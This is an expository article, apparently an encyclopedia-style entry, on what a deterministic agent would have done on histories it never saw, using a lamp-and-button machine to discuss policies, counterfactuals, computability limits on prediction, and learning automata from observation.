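# What a deterministic agent would have done: inferring counterfactual behaviour from a policy, and whether such counterfactuals are determinate

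## Policies, deterministic agents and two kinds of counterfactual

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. People, robots and trading programs are all agents, and Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* includes a lamp among its examples. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. Since the agent receives only one such sequence, it never carries out most of its policy.

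People still care about the unused part of a policy. An engineer investigating a crash wants to know whether the autopilot would have pulled up if the altimeter had shown a lower figure, and a game theorist wants to know what a player would have done at a point that play never reached. If the agent is deterministic, so that the same observations always lead to the same action, one could try to answer such questions by finding its policy and looking up the action. But finding the policy may be impossible, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers at all, and about what would make the answers correct.

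### Histories and policies

Suppose time comes in steps, and at each step the agent receives one observation and then takes one action. An observation history is the sequence of observations from the first step up to a given step. A history is realised if the agent actually receives that sequence, and unrealised otherwise. A policy is a function π that assigns an action π(h) to every possible history h, realised or not, like a table with one row for each history and an action in each row.

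Definitions of a history differ slightly. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) uses alternating sequences of states and actions that end in a state. A policy assigns each history a probability distribution over actions, and it is deterministic if, for every finite history, one action has probability 1. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, also records the agent's past actions along with its observations. For a deterministic agent, the record of actions is mostly redundant, because it can be worked out from the policy and the observations. But including actions adds histories that the agent can never reach, such as one in which it pressed a button that it would have left alone under its own policy. For now, a history will contain only observations.

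A deterministic agent need not live in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a deterministic world, roughly, as one in which the state of things at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes what happens afterwards. In an example from Cifuentes, an agent moves left or right among five positions in a row, and each attempted move may fail by chance. A deterministic policy fixes which move the agent attempts but not where it ends up. A deterministic world can also contain an agent that is not deterministic. Suppose a machine's actions depend on the temperature of the room, which it does not observe. It may then act differently after identical observations, in which case no function from observation histories to actions describes it.

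The agent's behaviour is the single path it takes, consisting of the observations and actions that actually occur. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* uses "behaviour" for the whole function, but the narrower sense is more useful for asking how much we can infer from one path about the rest of the table.

### The lamp machine

A small example illustrates the difference. On each of three days, a lamp shows red or green, and a machine either presses a button or does not. There are two histories by day one, four by day two and eight by day three, so a policy for the machine is a table with fourteen rows, one for each history. GR denotes the history in which the lamp was green on day one and red on day two, and so on.

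In the actual run the lamp is green on all three days and the machine never presses. The realised histories are G, GG and GGG. Here are three policies that fit this run: never press ("never"); press when today's lamp is red ("red today"); and press when any earlier lamp was red ("red earlier").

| History | Never | Red today | Red earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | no | no | no |
| R | no | press | no |
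| **GG** | no | no | no |
| GR | no | press | no |
| RG | no | no | press |
| RR | no | press | press |
| **GGG** | no | no | no |
| GGR | no | press | no |
| GRG | no | no | press |
| GRR | no | press | press |
| RGG | no | no | press |
| RGR | no | press | press |
| RRG | no | no | press |
| RRR | no | press | press |

The three columns agree only on the realised rows, in bold, so the run cannot distinguish these policies, which are three of the 2,048 that fit it. A red lamp on the first day would have distinguished them by the end of day two. The "red today" machine would have pressed on day one, "red earlier" would have pressed on day two whatever the lamp's colour that day, and "never" would not have pressed on either day.

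In Cifuentes's row of five positions, two policies are both meant to keep the agent in the middle, and they differ only in which way the agent goes from the two end positions. A trip one step right from the middle and one step back has exactly the same probability under both. This does not depend on the example being so simple.

### Programs

A program is the code or mechanism that computes a policy. Russell and Norvig stress the distinction between the "agent function", an abstract mathematical description, and the "agent program", a concrete implementation that runs on a physical system. Poole and Mackworth call these a "transduction" and a "controller". They explain that a controller cannot simply apply the transduction to the agent's whole history, because the agent has direct access only to its present observation and what it has remembered.

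A program for the lamp machine therefore needs two parts, one that chooses today's action and one that updates the memory. "Red today" needs only the current colour, but "Red earlier" needs the memory, which can be designed in more than one way. One program could store the full list of colours and search it each morning for a red. Another could store a single bit, initially 0, and set it to 1 at the end of the first red day. Both programs fill in the fourteen rows identically.

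Each deterministic program computes only one policy, which other programs may also compute. Wilson defines a stricter equivalence for agents that share a set of possible memory states. Two such agents are behaviourally equivalent if, from any memory state and in any deterministic environment, one round of interaction leaves the same memory, environment and reward. This definition covers memory only after the action the agent selects, so two equivalent agents may still differ in how they would update their memory after an action that neither ever takes.

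All these definitions assume that one can say where the agent stops and the world begins. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His possible observations and actions are clear. An agent that is physically part of the world it acts on is not guaranteed such a boundary. The lamp machine has a boundary like Alexei's by stipulation.

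### Indicative and subjunctive conditionals

"If the lamp had been red on day two, the machine would have pressed" is a counterfactual conditional. English has another kind of "if" sentence that is easy to confuse with it, and the standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from a 1970 work by Adams, is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

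- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first sentence is an indicative conditional, and it is true because somebody shot Kennedy, so if Oswald did not, someone else did. The second is a subjunctive conditional, and as far as anyone knows it is false, because Oswald acted alone and nobody was ready to take his place. An indicative conditional concerns what is actually the case, supposing its "if" clause is true, whereas a subjunctive conditional concerns a hypothetical course of events.

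The same split appears with the lamp machine. Suppose a technician has the record of the button but never saw the lamp. She can safely assert the indicative, "if the lamp was red on day two, the machine did not press that day", because the record shows no presses. Yet if the machine runs "red today", it is natural to reject the corresponding subjunctive, "if the lamp had been red on day two, the machine would not have pressed". The subjunctive is about how the machine responds to a colour, and the record shows only what it did under whatever colour there was.

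Philosophers mostly use "counterfactual" and "subjunctive conditional" for the same sentences, although "counterfactual" is slightly misleading because the "if" clause can be true. A doctor may say, as evidence that Jones took arsenic, that if he had taken it he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now. In nearly all the cases of interest with a deterministic agent, the "if" clause is false.

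### Response counterfactuals and action counterfactuals

Counterfactuals about an agent come in two kinds, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from confusing them. A response counterfactual is a claim about what the agent would have done on an observation it never received. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would have followed had the agent acted differently on the observation it did receive. Suppose the button rings a bell in the caretaker's office. "The machine would have pressed the button if the lamp had been red on day two" is a response counterfactual. "The caretaker would have come if the machine had pressed the button on day two, with the lamp green as it was" is an action counterfactual.

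If an observer has the machine's program, and it computes "red today", she can answer the question about the red lamp by reading the entry for GR, which is "press". The machine never used that row, but she can consult it without changing anything in the table. To answer the question about the caretaker, she has to suppose that the entry for GG is "press", when it is actually "no". Running the program on GG always gives "no", so her supposition conflicts with a result she can compute for herself. An observer who had only watched the machine would face a milder conflict, because his supposition would deny only something he saw happen.

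To suppose that a deterministic machine acted differently, we can imagine that it ran a different program, that something outside it pushed the button, or that the same computation returned a different output. Philosophers call the last of these a logical counterfactual. Wolfgang Schwarz finds logical counterfactuals in Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, in which an agent weighs its options by supposing different outputs of its own decision function. He asks why they do not have the agent suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses the other option, which is an ordinary claim that could have been true.

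The choice between these readings affects how much else has to change along with the action. Standard reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, treats a policy as separate from the world, so one can change the policy and leave the world alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that separation and uses "universes" that contain both the agent and its environment. In this framework, a machine that presses at GG belongs to a different universe from one that does not, and the environment in that universe may differ too, for instance because it contains other machines built from the same design.

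Response counterfactuals have their own difficulty, because everyday sentences rarely specify a whole history. Whether a "red today" machine would have pressed on day three if the lamp had been red on day two depends on the lamp's colour on day three, because the entry for GRR is a press and the entry for GRG is not. Most speakers would assume that day three stayed green, as it was. Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that counterfactuals in general depend on background facts in this way (a match would have lit if struck, provided there was oxygen) and that it is hard to say which facts those are without circularity. Specifying the full history removes the ambiguity about the lamp, but not about everything else in the room.

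### What can be inferred and what is determinate

Each of these counterfactuals raises two questions. The first is what an observer could infer about it, given a stated amount of information and computing power. The second is whether it is determinate, meaning that it has exactly one correct answer, whether or not anyone can know it.

Being determined is different from being predictable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. In any world much like ours, no intelligence that is itself part of the world could have the computing power to predict the whole future, even if the laws fix it, and parts of a world without deterministic laws could still be highly predictable. Laplace came close to equating the two in a passage the entry quotes, about an intelligence that knows every force and position at an instant and to which, given enough power of analysis, nothing would be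 uncertain. These remarks concern the actual future, but the difference is at least as great for events that never happen.

Suppose the program inside the lamp machine computes "red today", and grant for the sake of argument that this makes it true that the machine would have pressed at a red lamp on day two. The counterfactual is then determinate. But an observer who saw three green days and no presses, and who cannot open the casing, cannot infer it, because what she saw fits "never" equally well. No amount of computing power would give her the information she lacks.

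Now suppose the observer has the program. She correctly works out that the entry for GR is a press, which is all there is to infer from the policy. But the lamp was actually green on day two, and something else would have had to be different for it to be red. If someone had fitted another bulb, the machine would have pressed the button. If a wiring fault had turned the lamp red and also cut power to the machine's arm, it would not have. If nothing in the actual world determines which of these would have happened, the counterfactual has no single correct answer, even though the table has a definite entry for GR. A philosopher who thinks the only facts are the observations the machine received and the actions it took will reach this conclusion more directly. On that view, the observer has calculated correctly what the program specifies, but there is no fact about what the machine would have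 done if the lamp had been red on day two.

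## Working out the answer from the agent's policy or program

Whether there is a fact about what the machine would have done is one question, and how to calculate it is another. The calculation raises problems even for an observer who has the machine's exact program, assuming that a physical machine has one definite program.

### Running the program on a history that never happened

An observer who has the policy as a table only needs to look up a row, but tables soon become too big to write down. A lamp machine that runs for n days has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 histories, which is fourteen for three days and more than two billion for thirty. A program can be short and still produce any row, so in practice the observer works from the program.

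What would the version of "red earlier" that stores a single bit have done on day three if the lamp had shown green, red, green?

1. The observer writes out the complete history, GRG.
2. She starts the program with its initial memory, a bit of 0, and feeds it the colours in order. The green on day one leaves the bit at 0, and the program sets it to 1 at the end of day two, after the red.
3. She gives the program the green of day three together with this bit, and reads the output, which is "press".

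The machine's real memory is reliable only up to the day on which the imagined history departs from the real one. On the real day three its bit was 0, because the lamp had been green throughout, and with a bit of 0 the program returns "no". Using that bit is correct for GGR, where the first difference is on day three itself, but it is an easy mistake to use it when the histories differ earlier.

She needs no knowledge of the world outside the machine, because the history already includes what the lamp showed. She may need some if the question leaves part of the history open. Suppose pressing the button affects the lamp's colour the next morning, and she asks what would have happened on day three if the lamp had been red on day two. She then has to run the program for day two, work out how the lamp would respond, and run the program again with the resulting colour. If her model of the lamp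 is wrong, her answer about the machine may be wrong too.

### Limits on calculation

A policy assigns an action to every history, so a program that computes a policy always finishes. But an observer reading unfamiliar code may not know that it computes a policy. The program might return an action quickly on G and GG but run forever on GR. After waiting an hour for its output on GR, she cannot tell from the wait alone whether it will ever finish.

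No general method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program finishes. This theorem goes back to Turing's work in 1936. *Uncomputability and free will*, a 2012 paper, uses the construction behind it to represent an agent that falsifies predictions about itself. Suppose a method A always finished and correctly stated, for any program and input, whether the program would press. We could then write a program R that takes the code of any program, uses A to find out whether that program would press when given its own code, and does the opposite. When R is given its own code, it does the opposite of what A predicts, so A is wrong about R and cannot exist as described. A method for deciding which programs finish cannot exist either, because it would give us A: we could run the programs that finish and see whether they press.

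For many agents a deadline removes the difficulty. If the lamp machine has to act by sunset, the observer can run its program for as many steps as the machine would have had. If the program has produced no output after that many steps, the machine would not have pressed.

Questions about the whole policy are harder. Finding out whether any sequence of colours would make a three-day machine press takes at most fourteen runs. A machine that runs forever has infinitely many possible histories, and Rice's theorem (1953) applies. The theorem is that no general method can decide from a program's code whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

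The problem remains even if every row is easy to compute. Imagine a machine that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes. On day n it runs the first n steps of the search, and it presses only if the search succeeds at exactly step n. The observer can compute any row, but to know whether any row contains a press she would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists. Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. She can still easily tell from the code of "never" that it never presses.

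She can sometimes get the answer with less work than the agent would have done. If the machine stores the full list of past colours and searches it every morning, she can keep a single bit instead. But R shows why she cannot count on a shortcut. R has to run A and then do a little more, so if A is a predictor with a fixed time limit, R needs only slightly longer than that limit, and A still predicts it wrongly. The Time Hierarchy Theorem makes this idea precise, and *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) concludes from it that predicting an agent's choices might take as much computing power as the agent uses to make them.

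People often say that a "sufficiently intelligent" observer could work out what a deterministic agent would have done. She would need the program and the full history, and would have to calculate without error. Unless she found a shortcut, she would also need roughly as much time and memory as the agent would have used on that history, so what counts as sufficient depends on the agent.

She also has to be able to tell the agent's states apart. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) proves a result about this for cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Let k be the number of combinations of entity state and environment state that an observer can distinguish. If an entity with a finite lifetime lives in an environment that looks deterministic to the observer, and its intelligence, on the paper's measure, is greater than k, it must appear to contradict itself by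 behaving differently in what look like identical circumstances. In the lamp example, someone who sees the lamp but not the stored bit will see "red earlier" press on one green day and not on another, and may decide that it follows no rule.

### Why the policy must be deterministic

The observer's method relies on the program returning the same action whenever it receives the same history. Suppose instead that the machine consults a hidden bit U, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and consider a single day. In model A the machine presses if U is 1, whatever the colour of the lamp. In model B it presses if the lamp is green and U is 1, or if the lamp is red and U is 0.

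| Hidden bit | A on green | A on red | B on green | B on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | no | no | no | press |
| U = 1 | press | press | press | no |

Under either model, the machine presses half the time when the lamp is green and half the time when it is red, so the policies are identical. If the lamp is green and the machine does not press, U must have been 0 in both models. If the lamp had been red instead, the machine would not have pressed under A but would have pressed under B. In a third model, the machine tosses a separate coin for each colour, so what it did on green gives no information about what it would have done on red.

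Observing for more days will not help if each day brings a fresh bit and only one colour. The models differ in how they pair the response to green with the response to red, and separate probabilities for the two responses do not determine the pairing. But if every probability is 0 or 1, only one combination of responses is possible, so an observer can answer response counterfactuals from a deterministic policy alone.

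If the agent is randomised, she needs to know how chance affects its actions. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and an independent noise term. An action is then f(H, U), where H is the history and U is noise. To answer a counterfactual question, she infers the noise from what actually happened, makes the imagined change, and recomputes with the same noise. In the example, she infers that U is 0, changes green to red, and reads the "on red" entry in the U = 0 row for the correct model, but she can't use this procedure to find out which model is correct.

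Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, face the same problem in medicine when they ask whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. Several causal models can fit the same probabilities and give different answers. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, a common remedy is to assume monotonicity, which means that a treatment that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in an individual case. They propose a related assumption for cases with more than two outcomes, and stress that data cannot test such assumptions. In the lamp example, neither colour makes pressing more likely, so monotonicity applies in both directions and only model A satisfies it. If the machine was built to model B, the assumption gives the wrong answer every time.

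Another idea is to redescribe the system so that all the chance comes at the beginning. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves this is possible for partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of environments whose hidden state may change by chance as an agent acts. For any finite number of turns, each of these processes is equivalent to an environment in which only the initial state is random. The proof adds to the initial state a script that specifies how every chance event would turn out, including events that never come up. Once the script is drawn, everything is deterministic. The general construction can use far more states than necessary (for an example with five states it needs 488,281,250, although eight would do). The same method works on a randomised lamp machine. One can imagine it drawing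 one of the 16,384 possible deterministic tables before day one and following it to the end.

The scripts in the redescription must still contain the right combinations of outcomes. Armstrong gives two environments in which each of two actions leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance. The outcomes of the two actions are independent in the first environment, while a single hidden state fixes both in the second. An agent that acts once cannot tell which environment it is in. If two agents could share an environment, including its hidden state, and take different actions, they might find a pair of outcomes that is possible only in the first. Armstrong's equivalence preserves what such groups of agents would see, so his construction keeps whatever correlations the original model had, but it cannot recover them from the probabilities of a single agent's experiences.

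Much of what looks random in a computer comes from a deterministic generator started from a stored number. An observer who has that number can treat it as part of the machine's memory and use the ordinary method.

### When the prediction reaches the agent

If the lamp machine has a screen that displays the observer's prediction before the machine acts, the prediction becomes one of the machine's observations, and the action may depend on it. Let f(p) be what the machine does when the screen shows p. A displayed prediction p is correct only if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The table compares "red today" on a green day, a follower that does whatever the screen shows, and a contrarian that does the opposite.

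| Screen shows | "Red today", lamp green | Follower | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| "press" | no | press | no |
| "no press" | no | no | press |

"Red today" ignores the screen and has one fixed point, "no press". Any prediction displayed to the follower comes true. The contrarian has no fixed point, so every prediction displayed to it is false. Its policy is still as definite as the others, because it has one action in each row, and an observer with the program can find out what the contrarian would do in response to either message.

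If there are several fixed points, the observer influences the outcome by choosing among them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts stock prices for people who trade on its forecasts. A forecast that the market will fall can cause a sell-off that makes it fall. Game theorists have also built a theory of rational play on fixed points. In the approach that *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) traces to Dupuy, players assume that the others would have anticipated any choice they made, and they look for outcomes that would still occur if anticipated.

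Probability forecasts are easier to get right. If a machine presses with probability 1 − p when the screen shows a probability p of pressing, then "one half" is a correct forecast. At least one correct forecast always exists if the machine's probability of pressing changes without jumps as the displayed number changes. A deterministic contrarian's probability does jump. For example, it might press for all numbers below some threshold and for none above it, so that no displayed number is correct. The same problem can arise in election polling. Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish a forecast that allows for its own effect on voters. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that if enough supporters desert a candidate the moment a forecast says he will win, the actual vote jumps when the predicted vote reaches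 50 per cent, and there may be no correct forecast to publish.

The simplest remedy is to keep the prediction from the agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* suggests putting it in a sealed envelope that the agent opens only after acting. But Scriven argued that secrecy is not always enough, because a clever agent could work out the prediction. Suppose the agent cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option it takes, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out everything that information implies. If the information implied that the agent would choose a certain option, the agent would realise this and choose another. So the information either implies something false or implies no choice at all. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not". He also thought a computer could easily be programmed to behave this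 way, and concluded that determinism does not guarantee predictability in principle, although one could still explain the choice afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including the agent's attempt to reproduce the prediction, and the agent has to reproduce all of the predictor's work. The more one calculates, the more the other has to. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could do enough calculation at once.

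Suppose the lamp machine has an hour to reproduce the observer's calculation and does not press if it fails to finish. An observer with ten hours can simulate the machine's whole hour, see that it runs out of time, and correctly predict that it will not press. If the machine had more time than she did, it could finish reproducing her prediction and then do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson conclude that some predictor could do enough calculation to predict any particular agent, although some agent could also escape any particular predictor. It does not follow that some agent could escape every predictor. We could imagine an agent that keeps calculating for as long as it takes, but if its predictor did the same, neither would ever stop, so the agent would never act and there would be no action to predict.

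I find no fault in the reply as far as it goes, and it fits the earlier point that a "sufficiently intelligent" observer must have large resources compared with those of the particular agent.

### Observers inside the agent's world

An agent that tries to predict itself cannot have more resources than the agent it is predicting. Suppose it knows its own program and wants to learn what it will do at step t so that it can do something else. If it simulates itself one step at a time, the simulation reaches step t only after the agent has acted at that step, which is too late for it to do otherwise.

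A faster computer outside the agent could run a copy ahead of time and report the result before step t, but it would still have to search for a fixed point, which a contrarian lacks. The report is an observation, so the copy must receive the same report as the original to behave in the same way. The computer would therefore need the result before it could run the copy.

This argument applies only to an agent that would use knowledge of its action to do something else. It is sometimes overstated as a claim that no agent can know its action before taking it. A machine running "never" could store a correct proof that its program always returns "no", without simulating itself step by step. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* considers an agent that does not act against its own predictions, and suggests that if it models its own thoughts well enough, predicting its action amounts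 to deciding on it. An agent that has decided, and does not suffer from weakness of will, has also predicted its next action correctly.

Some limits hold however fast the observer can calculate. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers any device or person that can be set up with a question and then answers yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer about whether the quantity has that value. Wolpert proves that no device can infer every quantity. The proof uses a question about the device's own answer. If the question is "will your answer be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

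Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a version that looks more like a forecast. In a deterministic universe, all the states in which a computer is displaying "yes" at noon lead to a particular set of states by evening. If the computer has to state at noon whether the universe will be outside that set in the evening, it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly, even with unlimited computing power, and even if someone has programmed the right answer into it. A second theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if their set-ups are independent, meaning that any setting of one can occur with any setting of the other.

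A contrarian machine wired to the observer's screen is a physical example of the first theorem. It presses exactly when her answer is "no press", so she cannot predict it. A colleague who reads her screen can predict it, as long as the machine does not also react to him. As Scriven pointed out, an agent with only two options cannot defy both of two predictors who disagree. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity there is some possible device that infers it. His theorems rule out a single observer who can predict everything about a world that contains her. That is a much stronger ability than predicting one lamp machine whose behaviour does not depend on her answers.

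Predictions about unrealised histories mostly avoid these problems. Suppose the contrarian behaves like "red today" whenever its screen is blank, and that the screen was blank on the first two days, both green. On the evening of day two, the observer tells the machine that it would have pressed that day if the lamp had been red. The machine can react to the announcement on day three, but it cannot make her wrong, because the row for GR with a blank screen still contains a press.

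She can also ask about histories in which the screen showed something. If the lamp had been red on day two and the screen had shown "press", the contrarian would not have pressed, and she can say so afterwards. The obstacle returns only if the imagined history must contain a correct prediction of the action it leads to. For a contrarian, nothing can complete the sentence "If the screen had shown a correct prediction, the machine would have ...", because there was no correct prediction to show. Decision problems that stipulate a perfect predictor can have the same difficulty.

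She has to be more careful about future days. Suppose that on the evening of day two she puts the message "if the lamp is red tomorrow, you will press" on the screen, and the contrarian reacts to it the next day. The message is now part of every history the machine can reach on day three. The relevant row is therefore the one with two green days, her message and a red lamp, and the entry in that row is "no". Her prediction is wrong even if the lamp turns out green and nobody sees it fail.

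## Inferring the policy from observed behaviour

An observer who has the machine's program can work out any row of its table, but one who only watches the machine has to infer the policy from its behaviour, and a single run provides very little evidence.

In the all-green run, she sees three of the fourteen rows in the lamp machine's table. Each of the other eleven could contain a press or no press, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 deterministic policies fit the run. In general, if an agent can receive k different observations, can take m different actions and runs for n steps, it has N = k + k² + … + kⁿ possible histories. Any one run includes n of them, so mᴺ⁻ⁿ deterministic policies fit that run. For a lamp machine that runs for ten days, this is 2²⁰³⁶, a number with 613 digits.

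There are 16,384 possible policies before day one, and each day's action rules out half of those that remain. But the remaining policies are evenly split on every row the observer has not seen. Of the 2,048 policies that fit the run, 1,024 press on GR and 1,024 do not, and the same is true of RG, GGR and every other unseen row.

More intelligence would not change this. An observer can deduce an entry from the run only if all the policies that fit the run agree on it, and they disagree on every unrealised row. A cleverer observer could list the 2,048 policies faster, but she would have no grounds for ruling any out. In practice she would probably know other things, such as who makes lamp machines and what they are for, which could narrow the set. But that would be extra information, and a duller observer who had it could use it too.

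### Preferring simple policies

To infer more from the same run, the observer has to treat some policies as more probable than others before she sees anything. These starting probabilities are called a prior. After the run, she removes the policies it contradicts and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. Some priors do not help. If she starts by giving all 16,384 tables the same probability, every unrealised row will still have a one in two chance of a press after any run.

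A simplicity prior favours policies that short programs can compute. In the version that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Suppose the only candidates are the three policies from the original table, and their shortest programs have the following invented lengths.

| Policy | Program length | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
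| Never | 5 bits | 128 | 88% |
| Red today | 8 bits | 16 | 11% |
| Red earlier | 12 bits | 1 | 0.7% |

After three green days without a press, the observer will favour "never" and give an 11 per cent chance that the machine would have pressed if the lamp had been red on day two. Her probabilities are the same as before the run, because the machine would have behaved this way under any of the three policies. Another thousand green days would not change them either.

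The method goes wrong if the machine is less simple than it looks. If its makers built it to signal red lamps, its policy is "red today", but the observer is 88 per cent confident in "never", which has fitted so far only because the lamp has never been red. Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction is "press if the lamp is red", "red today" might have a shorter program than "never". For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a policy's shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference matters little after a long and varied record, but after three green days it can determine which policy the observer thinks most likely. Simplicity is used here only as a guide to which policy the machine probably has, although some philosophers also count it as part of what makes a law of nature true.

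Computing power helps with this method, because finding the simplest machine that fits a record can be very hard. Rivest and Schapire (1994) recount in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* that Angluin and Gold each proved in 1978 that finding an automaton with at most a given number of states that fits a sample of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. (An automaton is a machine with a fixed list of possible internal states, and no known method for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow.) Later results show that even approximate answers take too long to find, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently. An observer with enough computing power could find the simplest machine that fits the record, but it may not be the machine she is observing.

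### Choosing what the machine sees

All these difficulties arise because the observer cannot choose the colours. If she controls the lamp, she can choose which rows to fill in. Edward Moore studied this situation in *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956), in which an experimenter feeds inputs to a sealed automaton and records its outputs. A "simple" experiment uses one copy of the machine, and a "multiple" experiment uses several copies that start in the same state.

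Moore proved that no experiment of either kind can identify a machine if nothing else is known about it. For any machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart. This is because every experiment ends after some number of days. If it ends after a thousand, a machine that counts days could behave exactly like "never" for those thousand days and press at the first red lamp after that.

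A machine needs a lot of memory to count to a thousand, so the observer can exclude such cases if she knows a limit on the machine's memory. If two machines have at most n memory states each, they have at most 2n between them. We can group these states so that two states are in the same group if they lead to the same actions over the next day, whatever the lamp shows. We can then regroup them by their actions over the next two days, the next three, and so on. Each extra day may split some of the groups, but once a day splits none, no later day will. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting must end by day 2n − 1. Two machines that act alike on every history of 2n − 1 days will therefore act alike for ever.

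A machine with one bit of memory has two memory states, so three days are enough. The observer can take eight identical copies, show each a different three-day sequence of colours, and fill in all fourteen rows. This leaves one possibility, down from 2,048 after a single run. Given the one-bit limit, those rows also determine what the machine would do on any history of a million days. But the number of copies needed grows quickly with the number of memory states. With ten states, she would need 524,288 copies and sequences of 19 days.

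*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives a much more efficient procedure, which assumes a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks a history and asks what action the machine takes on it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher supplies a history on which it fails.

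Suppose the machine runs indefinitely and computes "red earlier".

1. The learner asks about G and R. The machine presses on neither, so the learner proposes "never".
2. The teacher rejects this and gives RG as a counterexample, because the machine presses on it.
3. The learner asks about GG and finds that the machine does not press. The machine did the same thing on G and R, but it acts differently if a green day follows, so its memory must differ after the two colours.
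4. After a few more membership queries, which all show the machine pressing once a red day has passed, the learner proposes "red earlier". The teacher accepts it.

The procedure always finds the exact automaton. The number of queries it needs is at most polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, so it grows far more slowly than in the exhaustive method. The learner does not need to know the number of states in advance, because the teacher's "yes" guarantees that the proposed automaton is correct.

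But an observer with a sealed machine has no such teacher, because anyone who could answer equivalence queries would already know the policy. She could instead test her proposal on randomly chosen histories. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares this substitute with equivalence queries. If a proposal is wrong on more than one in a hundred of the histories she might draw, the chance that it passes 299 independent tests is below 5 per cent. Passing is therefore good evidence about typical histories, but weaker evidence about rare ones, which an accident investigator may well be asking about.

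If the experimenter knows an upper bound on the number of states, she can replace the teacher's "yes" with a finite set of tests. Gold showed in 1972 that an experimenter who can reset an automaton and knows how many states it has can identify it in a finite time. Without knowing the number of states, she can still identify it "in the limit", meaning that her guesses eventually become correct and stay correct. She can't tell when that has happened, so she can never be sure what the machine would have done on an untested history. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* adds, however, that experimenters can still identify a large share of automata without knowing how many states they have.

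### Resets and copies

Most of these procedures let the observer start again with a machine in its original state. If she can't, she may never be able to test some rows. For example, machines A and B might both never press until the lamp has shown red. From the day after its first red lamp, A presses every day forever. B does the same if the first red lamp appeared on an even-numbered day, but never presses if it appeared on an odd-numbered day.

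An observer with one machine shows it a green lamp on day one and a red lamp on day two, and it presses every day from then on. Both machines would do this. She wants to know what it would have done if the first red lamp had appeared on day three. She can't find out from further experiments on this machine, because its first red lamp has already appeared. With a reset or a second copy, she could find out in four days.

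Rivest and Schapire describe the general problem. An automaton that cannot be reset will eventually enter a set of states it can never leave, and from then on an experimenter can learn only about those states. They therefore devised a method for automata in which the effect of every input on the internal state can be reversed, so no experiment permanently rules out another. Their program learned a model of a Rubik's Cube, which has about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a computer of the time, while visiting only a tiny fraction of the states. A large number of states is therefore not always an obstacle if the machine is regular enough. But the method depends on assuming a particular kind of regularity in advance, and machines A and B do not have it.

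Resetting is most convenient in a simulator. In the DeepMind technical report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used one to study small neural-network agents in grid worlds. Their simulator stores the random seed, the agent's memory and the state of the environment, which together determine everything that happens. An analyst can rewind a run to any step, change one thing and run it forward again.

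In one experiment, agents had to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass, and trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. When the floor and pill matched as they had in A's training, both agents reached the pill at least 98.7 per cent of the time, and an observer would naturally have concluded that both were looking for it. The researchers then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other end, so that the floor no longer indicated where it was. B still found the pill 99.6 per cent of the time, but A found it only about half the time, because it had learned to go by the floor. The lamp machine raises the same problem, since two policies can agree on the runs people happen to see but differ when someone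 changes one feature.

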